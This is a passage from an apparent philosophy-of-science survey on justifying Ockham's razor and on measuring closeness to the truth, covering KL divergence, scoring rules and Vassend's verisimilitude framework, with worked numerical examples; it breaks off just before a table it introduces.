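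The highest standard is *uniform convergence*, which requires the method to give the right answer at some fixed precision, known in advance, whatever θ is. No method can meet this standard, because any range around zero also contains other numbers. A range of ±0.001, for example, is compatible with both θ = 0 and θ ≠ 0.

The lowest standard is *pointwise convergence*, which requires only that the method eventually settles on the right answer. The precision needed can depend on θ. Many methods meet this standard, including some that give absurd answers at first.

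Pointwise convergence with *stability* is between the two. Stability means that the method never gives up the true answer once it has given it. One method that meets this standard is to answer "zero" while the range contains zero and "not zero" afterwards. If θ is zero, the method is right from the start. If θ is 0.003, it is wrong until the range is narrow enough to exclude zero, and right from then on.

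Stability also rules out returning "not zero" too early. Suppose a method returns "not zero" when the range is still −0.01 to 0.01. If θ is in fact zero, the method must switch to "zero" at some point to find the truth, say when the range is −0.001 to 0.001. But θ could also be 0.0005 given this evidence, and in that case the method would have dropped a true answer. So no method that is stable and sure to find the truth ever returns "not zero" while zero is still possible. The reverse mistake, returning "zero" when θ is not zero, doesn't violate stability, because a method that switches to "not zero" when the data exclude zero drops only a false answer.

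Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, uses this argument to answer Rudolf Carnap's 1945 objection that a long-run guarantee places no constraint on what to conclude today. Lin replies that a rule connecting two things can turn a requirement on one into a requirement on the other. If someone may drink or drive but not both, and she has to drive, then she must not drink. Stability connects today's answer to later ones in the same way.

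With random error, no range is certain to contain θ, so Lin lowers the standards from certainty to high probability. BIC's chance of the right answer tends to 1 for every θ, but AIC's does not when θ is zero. Lin thinks a justified method has to meet the highest standard that any method can meet, so he prefers BIC for this question. He reports that Konstantin Genin has proposed a statistical version of stability, in which the chance of the right answer never drops by much as the sample grows. BIC satisfies this only roughly in small samples. If the true mean is 0.05, BIC's chance of giving the right answer, "not zero", falls from 13% with 10 measurements to 5% with 100, before rising towards 1.

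### Can we trust what the simple theory predicts?

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, accepts that Kelly's argument is about truth and not just convenience, but objects that it gives us no reason to trust the simple theory's predictions now. In the example, the constant y = 1 and the parabola both fit measurements accurate to within 0.1, but at x = 20 the constant predicts 1 and the parabola 1.8. An engineer who needs that value today learns from Kelly's argument only that the constant is a better place to start an inquiry.

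Fitzpatrick uses aviation as an example. Standard aerodynamics fits every flight so far, and so does a grue-like rival which adds that airworthy planes will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Choosing the rival could make a scientist change theories one extra time, but passengers don't board planes because standard aerodynamics avoids that extra change. He argues that, as far as efficiency is concerned, a theory picked at random from those that fit the evidence might serve our immediate purposes equally well.

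Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. Kelly could say that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so it is unreasonable to ask him to. Fitzpatrick answers that prediction is so central to science that an account which justifies no confidence in it can't be adequate. Kelly could also let scientists hold degrees of belief, chosen so that they converge efficiently on the truth. But those degrees of belief would be justified by where they lead in the long run, while a passenger wants to know what will happen tomorrow.

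Fitzpatrick seems to be right about this, and Kelly comes close to conceding it when he says that nobody should believe a promise of immediate truth in choosing theories. The arguments from predictive accuracy that Kelly sets aside help a little, because they give a reason to expect a simple model to predict well when new data come from the same source as the old, such as more measurements between −2 and 2. They don't help with predictions at x = 20, or against the rival hypothesis that the source will change tomorrow.

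Lin has an easier reply, since he claims only that convergence is necessary for a method to be justified. He can also say that a passenger is asking a different question, about which theory predicts best, and that this question has its own standards.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, thinks that there is no general principle of simplicity to justify. He argues that when scientists appeal to simplicity, they are relying on facts about the case at hand. His main example is AIC, whose derivation does not assume that nature is simple. The penalty follows from assumptions about the data, chiefly that the true distribution belongs to the model being fitted, and we only interpret it afterwards as a reward for simplicity. The earlier calculation with a wrong variance supports him, since the correction needed was larger although the model was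 no more complex.

Norton also describes a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. Most people would conclude that it comes at about 12:00, rather than that it repeats a three-day cycle, because they know that traffic delays buses by varying amounts. If they learned that three drivers took turns on the route, the cycle would become a serious possibility, although it would be no simpler than before.

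This would also explain the passengers' confidence, which would rest on what engineers know about air and metal. Fitzpatrick mentions a similar view of Sober's as a possible way out of the puzzle. But Kelly can reply that these background facts are general claims that go beyond the evidence. Each has grue-like rivals that fit all past observations, and he believes only Ockham's razor can choose between them. Norton's account is convincing for statistical model selection, where we can trace a penalty to particular assumptions. It is less clear whether the account can explain how we came to accept the background facts.

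The two views are closer than they look, because Kelly's notion of simplicity also depends on background knowledge. For Kelly, a theory is simple relative to a question and a set of possible answers. Suppose physicists already knew that the law was either a constant or a line with a slope of at least 0.5. Measurements to within 0.1 would then settle the question, so Lin's highest standard would be achievable without Ockham's razor. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) makes a related point about learning from data in general. It identifies exactly when a learner can be guaranteed to eventually stop making prediction errors, and shows that an order of preference among finite sets of evidence is then enough to achieve this. The guarantee holds only if the truth is among the possibilities that the learner allows. The order need not put simpler theories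 first.

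## Does a smaller prediction error mean that a theory is closer to the truth?

Kelly and Lin defend Ockham's razor as a way of reaching exactly the right theory. Scientists often settle for a theory that is nearly right, and then they need a way to judge how close it is. Forster and Sober call predictive accuracy a measure of closeness to the truth. Their proposal has a clear basis, because a model with higher predictive accuracy also has lower KL divergence from the true distribution. But a model with low KL divergence can have features that few scientists would call close to the truth.

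### Closeness as weight of evidence

Philosophers who study truthlikeness came to KL divergence by another route. In 1980 Roger Rosenkrantz proposed it for laws that assign probabilities, such as the law of radioactive decay. He drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who defined the *weight of evidence* that an observation x gives to one hypothesis over another as the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they assign to x. If h* is the true distribution and h a rival, the weight of evidence for the truth is

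log [P(x | h*) / P(x | h)],

and its average over data from h* is the KL divergence of h. On this view, a hypothesis is close to the truth if it takes a lot of data to expose it as false. When a coin is fair, the hypothesis that it lands heads 60% of the time loses 0.020 per toss on average, so it takes about 100 tosses to build up 2 units of evidence against it. The hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time loses 0.51 per toss and reaches 2 units after four.

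Ilkka Niiniluoto adopted KL divergence as a measure of closeness to the truth in 1987. In *Approaching probabilistic laws* (2021), he pointed out that it breaks down when a law rules out something that sometimes happens. Suppose 95% of swans are white. The law "all swans are white" gives a black swan a probability of zero, so its KL divergence is infinite. The hypothesis that half of all swans are white has a divergence of 0.49, so it counts as closer to the truth. Niiniluoto thinks that any reasonable measure should favour the law, and this seems right. Navarro's example of a nearly true law that a single failure rules out raises the same difficulty.

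Niiniluoto's remedy is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With m = (p + q)/2, it is

½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, because m, the average of p and q, gives some probability to everything that p or q allows. It puts "all swans are white" at 0.018 from the truth and the fifty-fifty hypothesis at 0.142. But it no longer ranks hypotheses by their average log-likelihood, so anyone who adopts it gives up the idea that closeness to the truth is the same as predictive accuracy. Niiniluoto cites a survey of 45 distances between probability distributions. Several of them give similar rankings in his examples, but none is the obvious choice for every kind of law. Cevolani and Festa (2021), in *Approaching deterministic and probabilistic truth*, look for a single account that covers both kinds of truth.

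Niiniluoto also shows how to estimate a divergence when the truth is unknown, by averaging over the possible truths according to their probability given the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 and all chances of heads were equally likely beforehand. The average chance of heads is then 0.75, which is also the guess with the lowest expected divergence. By this estimate, a guess of 0.7 is slightly closer to the truth than 0.8, even though 0.8 is the frequency in the data.

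### Does the ranking depend on the language?

In 1975 the philosopher David Miller, who had helped to refute Popper's definition of truthlikeness, argued in *The Accuracy of Predictions* that comparisons of accuracy depend on the language we make them in. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each guess the temperature inside and outside a house.

| | Inside, x | Outside, y | u = x − y | v = x − 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
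| Truth | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ann's guess | 21 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Ben's guess | 22 | 12 | 10 | −2 |

Ann is closer on both temperatures, with an error of 1 on each against Ben's 2. But Ben is closer on both u and v, with errors of 0 and 2 against Ann's 2 and 3. The two descriptions contain the same information, since x = 2u − v and y = u − v. Someone who had always worked with u and v could call y artificial, just as we might call v artificial, because they would have to define y as u − v.

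The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Miller's objection with a non-numerical example. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory "cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, and the theory "cold, dry and still" has three. Now call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. In these terms, the truth is "hot, minnesotan and arizonan". The first theory becomes "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan", which has three mistakes, and the second becomes "cold, minnesotan and arizonan", which has one.

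One answer is that some properties are more fundamental than others, so that "rainy" picks out a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" does not. Science might supply evidence for this, for example by finding which properties take part in causal relations. Another answer is that the two vocabularies describe different spaces of possibilities, so sentences in one do not really translate into the other. But then two groups of researchers could respond to the same circumstances with theories that we would ordinarily call equivalent, and one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. This is hard to accept for anyone who hoped to use truthlikeness to show that science makes progress.

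Good's weight of evidence offers a better answer for theories that assign probabilities. A change of variables multiplies the density that each hypothesis gives to an observation by the same factor, so the ratio of the densities stays the same. Suppose a thermometer measures each temperature with an independent normal error of variance 1. Ann's guess then has a KL divergence of 1 and Ben's has 4. These divergences do not change if the researcher converts the readings into u and v, because the errors are converted too.

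The researcher would have to use different instruments to reverse the ranking. With one device that measures u directly and another that measures v, each with an independent error of variance 1, Ann's divergence is 6.5 and Ben's is 2. So KL divergence depends on what researchers measure and how precisely, but not on their vocabulary. This is an improvement, since which experiment was run is a matter of fact, but KL divergence still measures closeness only relative to an experiment.

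### A law with the wrong shape

Niiniluoto measures the distance between two exact laws, f and g, by the gap between their curves:

Δ(f, g) = (∫ |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ dx)^(1/p).

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean distance, which squares the gaps before adding them up. He then defines the truthlikeness of a law as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is its distance from the true law.

Suppose the true law is y = x for values of x from 0 to 1. Law A is y = x + 0.1, and law B is y = x + 0.05 sin(100x).

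| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| Distance from the true curve | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Truthlikeness, 1/(1 + Δ) | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Slope (true value 1) | 1 | between −4 and 6 |

The true law is a straight line. Law A has exactly the right slope everywhere, and shifting it by 0.1 would make it perfect. Law B's curve goes up and down about 16 times between 0 and 1, but B counts as closer to the truth when judged by mean squared error, because its error is an eighth of A's.

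The difference also matters to someone who only wants predictions, if they need to know how y changes with x. As x goes from 0.016 to 0.047, the true value of y rises by 0.031. Law A predicts this rise exactly, while law B predicts a fall of 0.069, even though B predicts the values of y more accurately.

The philosopher Alfonso García-Lapeña uses counterexamples to argue that Niiniluoto's measure captures only *accuracy*, which is getting the values nearly right. García-Lapeña's thesis, *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws* (2021), adds a second factor, *nomicity*, which is how well a law captures the behaviour of the system. He measures it by the similarity of the curves' shapes, using the Euclidean distance between their derivatives:

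(∫ (f′(x) − g′(x))² dx)^(1/2).

This is 0 for law A and about 3.5 for law B. Truthlikeness depends on both factors, so A can be closer to the truth than B despite its larger error.

Combining the factors is difficult because slopes depend on units. Suppose x is a length in metres and we add the two distances. Law A scores 0.10 and law B about 3.6, so A is closer. If we measure x in centimetres, law B becomes y = x/100 + 0.05 sin(x), and its slope differs from the true one by at most 0.05. The sum for B, averaged over the range, is now 0.07, while A's is still 0.10, so B is closer. A formula therefore needs a weight that sets how much an error in slope matters compared with an error in value. Miller's objection applies here too, since changing from metres to centimetres is only a change of language.

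García-Lapeña extends the account to probabilistic laws. He considers KL divergence the best available measure of their accuracy, but argues that two laws can be equally accurate while one implies more true facts about how the system behaves. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A normal distribution with mean 0.1 and the same variance has a KL divergence of 0.005. Multiplying the true density by 1 + 0.14 sin(100x) gives a distribution with almost the same divergence, but it has more than sixty peaks between −2 and 2, while the true distribution and the shifted normal each have only one.

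### Near misses and far misses

KL divergence also may not reflect how far a prediction is from what happens. Suppose a river's highest level next year will be low, middle or high, with true probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One forecaster gives these levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both forecasts have a KL divergence of 0.7 × ln 8, or about 1.46, although the first forecaster expects a middle level and the second expects a high one, which is further from the most likely level, low.

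The tie arises because KL divergence compares the probabilities of each outcome separately, regardless of the order of the outcomes. Swapping the labels "middle" and "high" would change neither the formula nor the result. KL divergence also avoids Miller's objection because it doesn't depend on the labels.

Niiniluoto calls such measures *vertical*, because they compare the heights of two distributions at each point. He proposes measures that also count *horizontal* distances, between the outcomes. We can picture a distribution as columns of material with a total mass of 1, one column for each outcome. To turn one distribution into another, we move material between columns. The work of each move is the mass times the distance moved, and the distance between the distributions is the least total work required. Mathematicians call this the *earth mover's distance*.

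If low and middle are half a unit apart and low and high are one unit apart, turning the truth into the first forecast means moving a mass of 0.7 by half a unit, which gives a distance of 0.35. The second forecast requires moving the same mass a full unit, which gives a distance of 0.70. Niiniluoto gives a similar example in which the true probabilities are all 1/3. A forecast of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 is at a distance of 1/6 from the truth, and a forecast of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 is at a distance of 1/4. KL divergence also ranks these two forecasts equally.

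KL divergence sometimes reflects how near the predicted values are to the true ones. For normal distributions with the same variance, it grows with the square of the distance between their means, because a normal distribution gives nearby values more probability than remote ones. The river forecasts do not have this shape. Horizontal measures can understate errors about rare events. If a high flood has a probability of 0.01 and a forecaster calls it impossible, assigning that 0.01 to "low" instead, the horizontal error is only 0.01, while the KL divergence is infinite. An insurer would have good reason to prefer KL divergence here.

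The comparison also depends on how we choose to measure the distance between outcomes. A "middle" water level may be halfway between low and high in height but almost the same as low in the damage it does. If we measure by damage, the first forecast would then be much closer to the truth than the second. Niiniluoto presents his proposal as a research programme and leaves the details to later work.

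### Scoring degrees of belief

A related dispute concerns people's degrees of belief. Many epistemologists hold that a good set of beliefs is an accurate one, and they measure accuracy with a *scoring rule*, which penalises each belief depending on whether it is true. The *Brier score* squares the difference between the degree of belief and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so a degree of belief of 0.7 in something true gets a penalty of 0.09. Predictive accuracy uses a different scoring rule, the logarithmic one, which penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

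These epistemologists want scoring rules to be *proper*, meaning that a person should always expect her own degrees of belief to do best. A rule that used the plain gap instead of its square would not be proper. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for that belief, but only 0.3 for being certain of the claim. So she could expect a lower penalty by exaggerating her belief, without any new evidence. The Brier score is proper. The logarithmic score is too, because KL divergence is never negative.

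Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that proper scores conflict with truthlikeness. Suppose the weather can be hot or cold and either rainy or dry, and that it will in fact be hot and rainy. The four possibilities can be combined into 15 propositions, such as "it will be hot". One person is certain that it will be hot and dry. Another divides her belief equally among the three false possibilities. Oddie's principle of *Proximity* requires that the first person be at least as accurate as the second, because she is certain of a possibility as close to the truth as any that the second allows. But the average Brier penalty over the 15 propositions is 0.53 for the first person and 0.36 for the second.

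The same score also gives 0.53 to someone who is certain that it will be cold and dry, and so is wrong on both counts. The philosopher James M. Joyce suggested that counting all of a person's beliefs would account for such differences. In his example, Kepler was wrong that the Earth's orbit is an exact ellipse and Copernicus was wrong that it is circular, but Kepler's error led him to more true beliefs about other things. Oddie replies that this cannot work in general, because any two complete but false answers to a question have the same number of true consequences and the same number of false ones. In the weather example, "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" each have four true consequences, counting the proposition that covers all four possibilities, and four false ones.

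Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proposed giving some propositions more weight than others. If only "hot" and "rainy" count, the Brier penalty is 1 for certainty of hot and dry and 2 for certainty of cold and dry, as it should be. Oddie shows that the conflict with Proximity remains. Suppose someone divides her belief equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", each of which makes one mistake. She believes "hot" and "rainy" to degree 0.5 each, so her penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the penalty for certainty of hot and dry.

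Any proper score with a maximum penalty of 1 behaves like this, provided that the penalty grows steadily with the error and treats truths and falsehoods symmetrically. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.5 would expect a penalty of 0.5 if she switched to certainty, since she would be completely right or completely wrong with equal probability. A proper score must therefore give her a penalty of no more than 0.5 for keeping her current degree of belief. Oddie proves that the penalty must be less than 0.5, so two half-errors always have a smaller total penalty than one whole error. He uses this to show that Proximity would force most of the weights to zero, which leads to a contradiction.

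Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong. Suppose there are three planets. One person is certain that there are four, and another divides her belief equally between two and four. Each of these numbers is off by one. Under Proximity, the second person cannot be more accurate than the first, but Schoenfield thinks that one can value both nearness to the truth and an even spread of belief. Her alternative requires only that, other things being equal, beliefs nearer the truth score better.

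She shows that proper scores can meet this requirement if they give weight to the right propositions. For a quantity such as the number of planets, these are propositions of the form "there are at most m". The same idea distinguishes the two river forecasts. Suppose the level turns out to be low. Then "at most low" and "at most middle" are both true.

| Forecast (low, middle, high) | Belief in "at most low" | Belief in "at most middle" | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
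|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 2.30 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 | 2.30 |

Weather forecasters use this version of the Brier score, which they call the *ranked probability score*. It is proper and favours the forecast that was nearer. The logarithmic score rates both forecasts equally because it depends only on the probability given to the level that occurred. A researcher who cares about near misses can therefore choose a different score without rewarding exaggeration.

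Schoenfield also finds a limit to this solution. Suppose again that there are three planets. Carla believes to degree 0.9 that there is one planet and to degree 0.1 that there are two. Dan also gives one planet 0.9 but puts the other 0.1 on five. Carla's beliefs are nearer to the truth, since two is off by one and five is off by two. But on "at most" propositions her Brier penalty is 1.81 and Dan's is 1.64, because his errors lie on both sides of the truth and partly offset each other. The plain gap ranks Carla first, with 1.9 against 2.0, but it is not proper. Schoenfield accepts this, arguing that evenness has practical value to someone who does not know what decisions she will have to make.

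Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, tries to block Oddie's proof in another way. He would score only the four complete, mutually exclusive possibilities and set their weights once the truth is known. To get the ranking he wants, he has to give zero weight to the possibilities that are wrong in one respect, so that believing in them adds no penalty beyond the one for not believing the truth. Even then, being certain of "hot and dry" only ties with dividing belief equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", and he wants certainty to score better.

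His solution also gives up propriety. Suppose the true possibility and the one that is wrong on both counts each have a weight of 1, and the other two have a weight of 0. Someone who believes "hot and rainy" to degree 0.6, "hot and dry" to degree 0.3 and "cold and rainy" to degree 0.1 expects a penalty of 0.336. If she moved the 0.1 to "hot and rainy", she would expect a penalty of 0.310. She could therefore expect a lower penalty from changing her beliefs without evidence, which proper scores are meant to prevent.

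Mărginean is more persuasive when he doubts that any single formula can capture closeness to the truth. Suppose a house full of able-bodied people contains 90 legs. He thinks a guess of 94 is closer to the truth than a guess of 91, because an odd number is impossible. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven likewise argues that the right way to score probability estimates depends heavily on context, since false hypotheses can approximate the truth to different degrees.

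### Right numbers, wrong parts

García-Lapeña's nomicity helps when a curve has the wrong shape, but Fatollahi describes errors that remain when both the values and the shape are nearly right.

If the truth is y = 2x + 1, the hypothesis y = 0.01x² + 2x + 1 has a slope that is off by at most 0.04 between x = −2 and x = 2. It does well on accuracy and nomicity but belongs to the wrong family of curves. The example of gravity and the ether showed that a tiny difference in form can support a different physical explanation.

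Suppose a crop's yield depends on rainfall alone, but a fitted law adds 0.01 times an irrelevant variable, the phase of the moon. If that variable and the noise both have a variance of 1, the extra term increases the KL divergence by 0.00005 per observation, so the expected loss reaches 2 units only after 40,000 observations. This error is negligible for prediction, but the law wrongly includes the moon among the things that affect the crop.

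*Merged partial causes.* Suppose one cause contributes sin(x) to a quantity and another contributes sin(2x). Between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, the polynomial

y = 3x − 1.5x³ + 0.275x⁵

differs from their sum by at most 0.0002, and its slope is off by less than 0.003. Yet it has three terms, none of which corresponds to either cause.

Fatollahi does not claim that a theory has to get these things right to count as approximately true, but it does have to get them right to tell us what the world contains and how it works. We may be able to add factors to García-Lapeña's formula, such as a count of superfluous variables. But each factor would need its own weight, and researchers could apply it only if they already knew the true structure. Predictive accuracy has the advantage that researchers can estimate it from data.

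### Closeness over which inputs?

Fatollahi points out another way in which closeness depends on the experiment. When a law relates y to x, its KL divergence averages over the values of x, so it depends on how often each value occurs. Suppose the true law is y = x², and compare the hypotheses y = x and y = 2x − 1.

| Values of x, all equally common | Mean squared error of y = x | Mean squared error of y = 2x − 1 |
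|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

A researcher who takes measurements between 0 and 1 will correctly find that y = x is six times closer to the truth than the other hypothesis, while one who measures between 1 and 2 will correctly find that it is five times further away. We can't infer from either result which hypothesis is closer to the truth overall, and there may be no answer until someone specifies which values of x matter.

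A theory's predictions have succeeded only for the values that scientists have observed, so those values must matter. Fatollahi considers two reasons for thinking that a successful theory is also close to the truth for unobserved values. One is that scientists have repeatedly extended the range of their observations and found that the best theories still worked. The other is that a theory that holds everywhere leaves less to explain than one that holds only up to some unexplained limit.

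He thinks these reasons justify only modest confidence. We should trust a regularity less outside the observed range than between observed values, and more if it is a fundamental law than if it merely summarises phenomena. The parts of a theory that directly yield predictions tend to be summaries of this sort. In his view, defenders of approximate truth should say that a theory can be close to the truth within a certain range, as Newtonian mechanics is. But laws of very different forms can nearly coincide within that range, so this kind of closeness gives little reason to believe what a theory says about the underlying structure.

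## How should hypotheses be compared when all of them are false?

Scientists often know before they collect any data that every hypothesis they are considering is false. Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, gives the example of family trees of species and languages. In these trees, a lineage always splits into two, the split happens instantly, and the branches never influence each other afterwards. But species sometimes interbreed after separating, and languages borrow from neighbouring languages, as English did from French. Researchers who compare such trees can at best hope to find the one closest to the real history.

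The usual ways of comparing hypotheses don't fit this aim. A Bayesian probability is normally a degree of belief that a hypothesis is true, so a researcher who knows all the trees are false should give each a probability of zero. Bayes's theorem multiplies this prior probability by the likelihood, so the probability stays at zero whatever the data.

Some statisticians avoid prior probabilities and rely on the *law of likelihood*, according to which evidence E favours the truth of H₁ over the truth of H₂ if and only if P(E | H₁) > P(E | H₂). Vassend objects that if we know both hypotheses are false, no evidence can favour the truth of either. Yet one of them will almost always have the higher likelihood, so the law gives the wrong answer.

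One could add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the others is true". Sprenger (2019) objects in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* that it would receive nearly all the probability and leave almost nothing to distinguish the other candidates. One could also replace each hypothesis H with "H is the best of the candidates", which could well be true. Vassend (2018) rejects this in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* because the new statement has no likelihood. For example, two heads in a row have a probability of 0.09 if the chance of heads is 0.3, but no definite probability if we know only that 0.3 is the best value on the list, since many different coins could make that true.

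### Supposing and approximating

Sprenger keeps the hypotheses as they are and changes what their probabilities mean. He thinks likelihoods are already hypothetical. "If we roll a fair die twice, the chance of two sixes is 1/36" is true even if no die is perfectly fair. We suppose that the die is fair and adopt the degree of belief that would then be right. Sprenger extends this reading to the probabilities of the hypotheses. If a biologist gives a tree a probability of 0.7, this is how strongly she would believe in it on the supposition that one of the candidate trees is true, so she can consistently refuse to bet on the tree at any odds.

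Vassend proposes that a probability of 0.7 for a tree should mean a degree of belief of 0.7 that this tree is closer to the truth than any other candidate. Researchers then need a measure of closeness, and he thinks the right one depends on their goals. Suppose they use straight lines to relate the lowest air pressure in a tropical storm to its highest wind speed, knowing that the true relationship is a curve. Someone designing a building to survive storms will want the line whose worst error is smallest. If she knows that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure, some very steep lines cannot have the smallest worst error, so she should give them a prior probability of zero.

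If closeness meant the smallest gap between the line and the curve at any point, every line that crossed the curve would count as perfectly close. Steep lines would then deserve more probability, because they are more likely to cross it. Nobody would want that measure, but a researcher could reasonably choose to measure either the worst error or the average error. Vassend concludes that a rational prior depends partly on a researcher's goals. Bayesians usually let goals affect the value they place on outcomes, but not their probabilities.

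Vassend also argues that the two readings are equivalent. He follows the philosopher David Lewis, who evaluated "if A were true, B would be true" by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. A ranking of worlds by similarity yields a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, agrees with the basic idea but thinks the technical details need correcting.

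Sprenger's own version does not require Lewis's ranking. He treats Vassend's reading as one of several ways to choose prior probabilities once we suppose that some candidate is true.

This difference affects how a researcher should respond to data. Suppose the only candidates for a coin's chance of heads are 0.75 and 0.5, and the true chance is about 0.631, so both have the same KL divergence from the truth. In about 79% of samples of 10,000 tosses, one candidate's likelihood will be more than a million times the other's, and each candidate will be favored about half the time. After such a sample, we should be nearly certain which value is right if we suppose that one of them is, but undecided about which is closer to the truth, because they are equally close. Ordinary Bayesian updating therefore suits Sprenger's supposition but can mislead someone who adopts Vassend's reading.

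### A straight line for a curve

Vassend's main argument against the likelihood is that it can systematically favour a hypothesis further from the truth. We can work out the builder's problem for a simple curve. Suppose the truth is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, all values of x are equally common, the measurements have normal errors, and the candidates are straight lines.

As data accumulate, the likelihood increasingly favours the line y = ax + b with the smallest average squared gap from the curve. The gap is x² − ax − b, and its average square is smallest when the gap, and the gap multiplied by x, both average zero:

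1/3 − a/2 − b = 0 and 1/4 − a/3 − b/2 = 0.

The solution is y = x − 1/6. The line with the smallest worst error is y = x − 1/8. It misses the curve by 1/8 at both ends and in the middle, and any other line would miss by more at at least one of these three points.

| Line | Gap at x = 0 | Gap at x = ½ | Gap at x = 1 | Worst error | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.0056 |
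| y = x − 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.0073 |

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected log-likelihood of y = x − 1/6 is 8.7 units higher after 100 measurements, a likelihood ratio of almost 6,000. After 1,000 measurements the difference is 87 units, so the builder would become increasingly confident in a line whose worst error is a third larger than necessary.

Forster and Sober had already accepted that likelihood is a poor guide when models have different numbers of adjustable parameters. Vassend's example extends the problem to hypotheses of the same form, for which Forster and Sober thought likelihood was adequate.

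The conflict would disappear if the builder took half of her measurements at x = ½ and a quarter at each end, because the likelihood would then lead her to y = x − 1/8. But this design works because the true curve is a parabola, so a researcher who doesn't know the curve's shape can't rely on the design.

### Matching the evidence to the aim

Vassend's remedy is to replace the likelihood with a measure of evidence that suits the chosen measure of closeness. He requires two things of the new measure, written Ev(E | H). It must be *consistent*, which means that with enough data it favours the hypotheses closest to the truth. It must also be *coherent*, so that

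Ev(E₁, E₂ | H) = Ev(E₁ | H, E₂) × Ev(E₂ | H).

Researchers then reach the same result whether they consider the data all at once or one piece at a time. As in Bayes's theorem, they multiply each hypothesis's Ev by its prior probability and rescale the products to add up to 1.

His main application is to *cladistic parsimony*, a method that prefers the family tree requiring the fewest *homoplasies*, traits that evolved separately in more than one lineage. If a tree T needs n homoplasies to account for the data, coherence leads to measuring the evidence for T by a⁻ⁿ, where a is some number greater than 1, so each additional homoplasy divides the evidence by a.

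Suppose a biologist compares two evolutionary trees for four species. One is ladder-shaped, with species branching off one after another, and the other first splits into two pairs. The philosopher Joel Velasco has argued that a tree's prior probability should be proportional to the number of orders in which its splits could have happened. The paired tree gets twice the prior probability of the ladder, which allows only one order, because the species in either pair could have separated first.

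If the ladder requires 5 homoplasies and the paired tree 6, ordinary parsimony favours the ladder. In Vassend's version the odds in favour of the ladder are a/2, so the biologist should prefer the paired tree if a is 1.5 and the ladder if a is 3. Vassend recommends a value between 1 and 2 for four species, because above 2 the prior could never outweigh a difference in the number of homoplasies.

The formula lets biologists combine parsimony with background knowledge, which the ordinary method leaves out. But the result depends on a, and biologists can determine a only if they say exactly what they mean by a tree's closeness to the true history. Vassend says they rarely do this. He also assumes that trees with fewer homoplasies are closer to the truth, so the example gives biologists who doubt this no reason to use parsimony.

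The statisticians Bissiri, Holmes and Walker proposed a related method in 2016, often called *general Bayesian updating*. The researcher chooses a loss function l(H, x), which measures how badly hypothesis H does on observation x, and updates by the rule

new probability ∝ e^(−w·l(H, x)) × old probability.

The number w sets how much weight the data get relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, the rule is Bayes's theorem. Losses from separate observations add up, so the method is coherent in Vassend's sense. His parsimony measure has a similar form but is not a special case of the rule, because homoplasy counts from separate data sets need not add up. Two data sets may require the same homoplasy, which he counts only once.

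This method helps the builder only a little. She could use the fourth power of each error as the loss, which penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. With the same noise as before, she would get about y = x − 0.161, whose worst error is 0.161 instead of 0.167. Even without noise, the worst error would be 0.151. Minimising a loss summed over measurements keeps errors small on average, while the worst error depends on the few places where the line fits badly.

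She could instead take many readings at each of many values of x, average the readings at each value, and choose the line whose largest gap from those averages is smallest. This method would be consistent, but she would then have a good estimate of the curve itself and would need the line only as a convenient summary.

### Averaging over the possible truths

Niiniluoto had earlier proposed a way to keep ordinary probabilities. He assigns them to the possible truths, one of which must be correct, and not to the false hypotheses under comparison. The *expected truthlikeness* of a hypothesis H, given evidence E, is

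ver(H | E) = Σ P(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(H, Cᵢ).

Each Cᵢ is a possible complete truth about the subject, P(Cᵢ | E) is its probability given the evidence, and Tr(H, Cᵢ) is how close H would be to the truth if Cᵢ were correct. He estimates how far a guess about a coin's chance of heads is from the true chance in the same way.

The builder can use this formula because the worst error is one of Niiniluoto's distances between laws, the limit of his distance between two curves as the exponent p grows. Suppose she assigns probability 0.7 to the true law being y = x² and 0.3 to its being y = x³. The table gives truthlikeness as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the worst error.

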